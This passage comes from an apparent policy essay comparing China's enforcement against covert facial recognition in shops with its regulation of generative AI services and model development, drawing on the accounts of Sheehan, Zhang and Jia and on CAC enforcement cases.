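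Sheehan expected narrow AI rules to lead up to a general AI law, but the study left out the PIPL and local rules. The law on facial data developed in the opposite order, with the general law, the PIPL, in 2021 and the narrow rules in 2025. The narrow rules also dropped protections from their draft, such as the limits on recognising people at a distance. Officials may have learned that those limits were unworkable, but pressure from industry would explain the change equally well.

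### Leniency, crackdown and leniency again

The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang sees repeated cycles of regulatory easing and tightening. In *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, an interview in The Strategist, she blames a rigid hierarchy in which information is often passed on poorly. Regulators tend to act only once a problem is serious, when changing course is harder. The public also has to "yelp to be heard", as Zhang (2022) writes in *Agility Over Stability*.

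Zhang's main example is China's internet giants, which regulators indulged for years before beginning a campaign against them in October 2020. In an excerpt from her book *High Wire*, she reports that Alibaba and Meituan paid a combined $3.3 billion in antitrust fines in 2021.

Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks AI regulation has turned lenient. The April 2023 draft rules on generative AI required accurate training data and output, and gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced illegal content. The final text that July required only appropriate measures and dropped the deadline. Zhang reads this change as a signal to investors, during an economic slump, that the government wanted the industry to grow. The state also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, which gives it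 further reasons to regulate them leniently.

Regulation of shop cameras went through a similar cycle. Caixin Global (2019) found that facial recognition systems were freely on sale, that no law specifically covered them, and that Tencent and Alibaba were among the technology's backers. Building managers in Shanghai had quietly put such cameras in lifts. Nanjing's order came in the same month that regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, the financial technology company, and fines for face capture followed in 2021. The 2023 draft on facial recognition then lost several of its stricter provisions, as the generative AI draft had. No camera supplier, the kind of business here closest to the AI industry, is known to have been penalised.

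The size of the fines fits Zhang's account less well. Kohler was fined 500,000 yuan at the height of the crackdown, while the two internet companies together paid more than 40,000 times as much. Local authorities also kept inspecting venues for compulsory face scans in 2024, 2025 and 2026, when one might expect them to relax if Zhang's account were right. She could answer that making a gym offer a QR code costs the AI industry almost nothing. The crackdown cannot explain the PIPL's origins, because the law was on the legislature's plans well before October 2020, but the crackdown may have made local offices keener to enforce existing rules.

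### The state as protector

In *Authoritarian Privacy*, Jia (2024) argues that China's leaders passed privacy laws partly to keep the surveillance state going. Leaks, scams and intrusive apps had made people angry. The central state could win support and soften criticism of its own intrusions by presenting itself as the public's protector against criminals, companies and careless local officials. Jia accepts that economic growth, foreign influence and national security also mattered, but thinks they explain the laws only in part.

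Some of the evidence for public anger is specifically about facial recognition. Jia cites a 2019 survey of 6,600 internet users in which 17% of Chinese respondents accepted private companies' use of facial recognition, compared with 20% in Britain and 30% in the United States. In another survey, 75% of respondents wanted a traditional alternative to face scans, which is roughly what the 2025 Measures required. By August 2021 the debate was the subject of an MIT case study, Brown, Statman and Sui's *Public Debate on Facial Recognition Technologies in China* (2021).

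State bodies answered this anger publicly. After the 2021 gala, Shenzhen's legislature called for public interest suits over personal information. Prosecutors in one Shenzhen district formed a unit to investigate shops and advertised the results as practical work for the masses. In Zhejiang province, a court ruled against an estate agency that had collected facial data without consent, and suggested that the market regulator in the city of Haining step in. The regulator fined the agency and then made surprise inspections of similar businesses. Nationally, prosecutors' public interest filings on personal information rose from 147 in 2019 to 5,188 in the first nine months of 2022.

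Jia's reading best explains why the authorities punished showrooms, developers and parks, while restrictions on facial recognition, as Sixth Tone noted, rarely affected the police's own networks. It also explains why so much of the exposure came from a state broadcaster.

The reading explains cases less well when there was no company to blame. In 2024 police told hotels to stop scanning the faces of guests with valid documents, a practice the authorities had encouraged. A search for public approval would not explain the exemption for research either, though few people would have noticed it. Jia also relies heavily on speeches, state media and model cases, which show how the state wants people to see it. A government that only wanted to protect shoppers would publish much the same material.

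These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Sheehan mostly explains how officials write rules, while Zhang explains when they enforce them harshly and Jia explains against whom. One measure can also have several motives. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions, which the University of Cologne describes as the first national regulation dedicated to such services. The rules are narrow, as Sheehan would expect, and they address users' emotional dependence, which fits Jia's account.

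The accounts differ more over dangers that the public has not yet experienced, such as a model that behaves badly inside the company that built it. In Sheehan's account, experts could alert officials to such a danger before anyone complained. If Zhang and Jia are right, regulators would probably be slow to act, because nobody outside the company would be angry.

### Two generative AI cases

The CAC's notice of 15 September 2026 described two generative AI services as well as the Chongqing property company. One was a mini-program, a small app that opens inside the messaging app WeChat, run by a technology company in Sichuan. It chatted with users by text and generated pictures. The company did not visibly label the output as AI-generated, even in files that users exported. It also left out the hidden label that providers must add to a file's metadata, and it had not carried out the required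 security assessment. The authorities ordered the mini-program offline.

The CAC cited three sets of rules against it, issued in 2018, 2022 and 2025. This is a small example of the layering that Sheehan describes.

A company in Jiangsu had two websites that answered users' questions by passing them to several large AI models made by other companies. The CAC called this an "API relay" (an API is the interface through which one program uses another). It is unclear from the notice whether users paid. The company had not done a security assessment. The local CAC office warned it, ordered it to correct the problem and disciplined those responsible.

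The property company received a fine, but according to the notice, neither AI company did. The CAC identified no victims in either AI case and cited only a risk to "content security". Regulators can therefore act before anyone complains, at least when a company has skipped a step that they can check.

### What an inspector can see

The table compares shop cameras with AI services and with the work that AI companies do out of public view.

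| | Shop cameras | AI services open to the public | Model training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| How violations come to light | Reporters, complaints and visits | Anyone can test the service | Company records, insiders or inspectors with access |
| Number to watch | Hundreds of thousands of shops may have the equipment | At least 2,200 registered services and applications | Few leading developers, many smaller ones |
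| What deletion can undo | Future recognition, if no copies exist | Future use, but not content already shared | Little, unless every copy of the model goes too |
| Who is upstream | Camera and software suppliers | Model makers, app stores and host platforms | Chip and cloud computing companies |

An official could have checked the Sichuan mini-program from a desk by asking it for a picture, looking for a label and reading the file's metadata. The CAC also keeps a list of generative AI services that have filed, so it can look for services that aren't on the list. In the Chongqing property case, by contrast, officials had to find the cameras and the stored faces.

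A camera is still easier to find than a training run. Someone outside a data centre cannot see which model the computers are training, what data they use or how the company's staff use the model before its release. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, said that 238 large language models, the type of system behind chatbots, had appeared in China by January 2024. Zhang reports that only about 40 had approval for public use. The other 200 or so may have been legal, because the 2023 rules do not cover models that companies use internally or offer only to other businesses. The rules therefore gave regulators no routine way to find out what such models did.

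Reporters learned about shop cameras partly because suppliers wanted customers and talked freely about their products. A company that keeps an AI model to itself isn't trying to sell it and has less reason to talk about it, so outsiders would depend more on employees willing to speak.

### Why taking a service offline can be quicker

One order withdrew the Sichuan mini-program from all its users, because they all reached it through WeChat, whereas Kohler's staff had to take down or switch off equipment in 222 stores. The practical difference is large, although the two cases cannot be compared in days because the CAC did not publish how long the Sichuan case took.

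App stores give regulators the same kind of shortcut. In 2023 Apple removed about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store on official orders, Zhang reports. People's Daily Online's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo have rechecked apps they already list. The campaign had dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps by September 2026. Regulators could reach so many partly because a few large companies did much of the checking.

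Camera suppliers could do similar work. Ovopark and its rivals could refuse to switch on face matching until a shop showed them its notice and consent process. The 2023 draft on facial recognition covered suppliers, but the final text does not. The rule that face data must normally stay on the device lowers the risk of one enormous leak, but it may also make central enforcement harder because it removes the cloud account that a regulator could order a supplier to close. AI models that anyone can download pose the same difficulty, because each copy runs without the developer's help.

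Removal has limits even for online services. A developer can return under another name, and the figure of 2,400 does not show how many services came back. Pictures that users saved from the Sichuan mini-program also still have no labels.

### Holding the supplier responsible

In the Jiangsu case, the CAC punished the relay and mentioned no action against the companies whose models the relay used. The CAC did not name the models, so it is unclear whether their makers were Chinese companies that it could easily have acted against. The Xpeng case ended similarly, with a fine for the carmaker and no known penalty for Ulucu.

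The model maker could probably have stopped the relay faster than the regulator did. The websites had to send each question through the model's interface, so the model maker could have cut off their access once it knew what they were doing. A camera supplier that runs its clients' software in the cloud could cut off a client in the same way.

The argument for requiring suppliers to check their customers is stronger for shop cameras than for general AI models, although Chinese regulators have hardly tried such a requirement for shop cameras. A company that sells face matching to bathroom showrooms knows quite well what its customers will do with it, while the maker of a general model has customers with thousands of different purposes and cannot foresee them all.

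### What deletion leaves behind

Guo Bing told Sixth Tone that a verdict that only ordered his data deleted would be "basically a waste of paper" if the park kept its policy. Deleting a shop's records also does little for its customers if someone has already copied the data. Jia describes a 2020 investigation in which journalists found online sellers offering facial data for as little as half a yuan per face. For 35 yuan, a seller would include software for changing the face's features and expressions.

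With a trained model, deletion can fail even if nobody has leaked anything. Training on a set of faces changes the numbers inside the model, and those numbers stay the same when the company deletes the pictures. To remove the faces' influence reliably, the company would have to retrain the model without them. A regulator that orders the company to delete only the pictures would let it keep most of what it wanted from them.

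Zhang warns in her 2024 article that China can respond forcefully to a crisis but that delay can make the damage very hard to reverse. This warning matters more for AI models than for cameras. Regulators can still remove cameras from a showroom after a delay, but once a company has released a harmful model for download, they can punish the company but cannot recall the copies.

### Rules that govern use and leave development alone

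The 2025 Measures exempt research and algorithm training, which CSET called a loophole. The 2023 generative AI rules exempt systems that are not open to the public. In both cases, the CAC seems to have narrowed the rules after the draft stage. The facial recognition draft had no exemption for research and training, and Zhang lists the limit to public services among the ways the final generative AI rules were softer than the draft.

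There is a sensible argument for this division between use and research. The harm occurs when the software is used, as when a sales office recognises a home buyer's face and the buyer loses a discount. Rules on use target that harm directly, and officials can test a product more easily than they can judge a research project. The division mostly works for shop cameras, although a supplier could still pass off a collection of shoppers' faces as research material.

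The division works much less well when the danger can arise before release. Thieves could steal an unreleased model, or staff could misuse it, and a check at launch would come too late. Zhang points out that the 2023 rules leave experiments, research and industrial uses largely unregulated. She adds that even for public services, the security assessment focuses on controlling information and neglects other kinds of safety.

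Launch rules have some influence on development. A company that plans to offer a chatbot to the public must disclose its training data to the registry, so it has a reason to choose the data carefully and keep records from the beginning. But this affects only companies that intend to launch. A company that used its most capable model only for its own research would never face the assessment.

If the rules were extended to development, regulators would need a way to decide which projects to inspect. The facial recognition register covers only large databases, so it misses small ones that may be very valuable. A threshold based on the computing power used in training would similarly catch the largest models but miss a small one built for a dangerous purpose.

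### The case against any lesson for frontier AI

Retail cameras may be too different from frontier AI, the most capable general models, to offer lessons for regulating it. Face matching in a shop does one thing that officials understand, and the remedy is cheap, whereas developers of frontier models cannot fully predict what their systems will be able to do. The political stakes also differ. The Chinese state gave up almost nothing by restricting cameras in bathroom showrooms, but a Chinese legal scholar whom Zhang quotes called the failure to develop AI "the biggest threat to our national security".

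Revising rules after harm occurs is also a poor way to regulate any AI system whose first serious failure could be catastrophic. Between 2019 and 2025, China went from exposure of covert facial recognition to small fines, a general law and then narrower rules. Shoppers lost privacy and sometimes money in those years, but the authorities had time to try again.

Because of this objection, the record does not justify optimism about regulating other AI systems. Shanghai took 133 days to fine Kohler, but that is almost no evidence of how quickly China would stop a dangerous training run, or whether it would want to.

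Shop cameras were arguably easier to regulate than other AI systems. Officials had visible equipment to look for, laws that already applied, help from state television and opponents with little political influence. They still never established how many shops captured faces, and the supplier with the largest known database has received no known penalty. If companies' control of the evidence hindered enforcement against visible cameras, it should be a greater obstacle with software that nobody outside the company can see. Regulators of other AI systems may therefore run into the same failures without being able to repeat the successes.

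That reply is persuasive but incomplete, because some of the failures may reflect low priority rather than difficulty. A government could put a permanent inspector in every leading AI laboratory, because there are few of them, but not in each of the 300,000 stores that Ovopark claims to serve. The camera cases give no reason to think that laboratory inspectors would fail, because nobody tried anything similar.

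The Chinese cases suggest that an inspector of AI companies would need the right to examine their computers and records. Kohler said it had saved no facial data, but the regulator found 2.2 million pieces of it. An AI company could make a similar claim about a model it has never released, and without that right, nobody outside the company could tell whether the claim was true.
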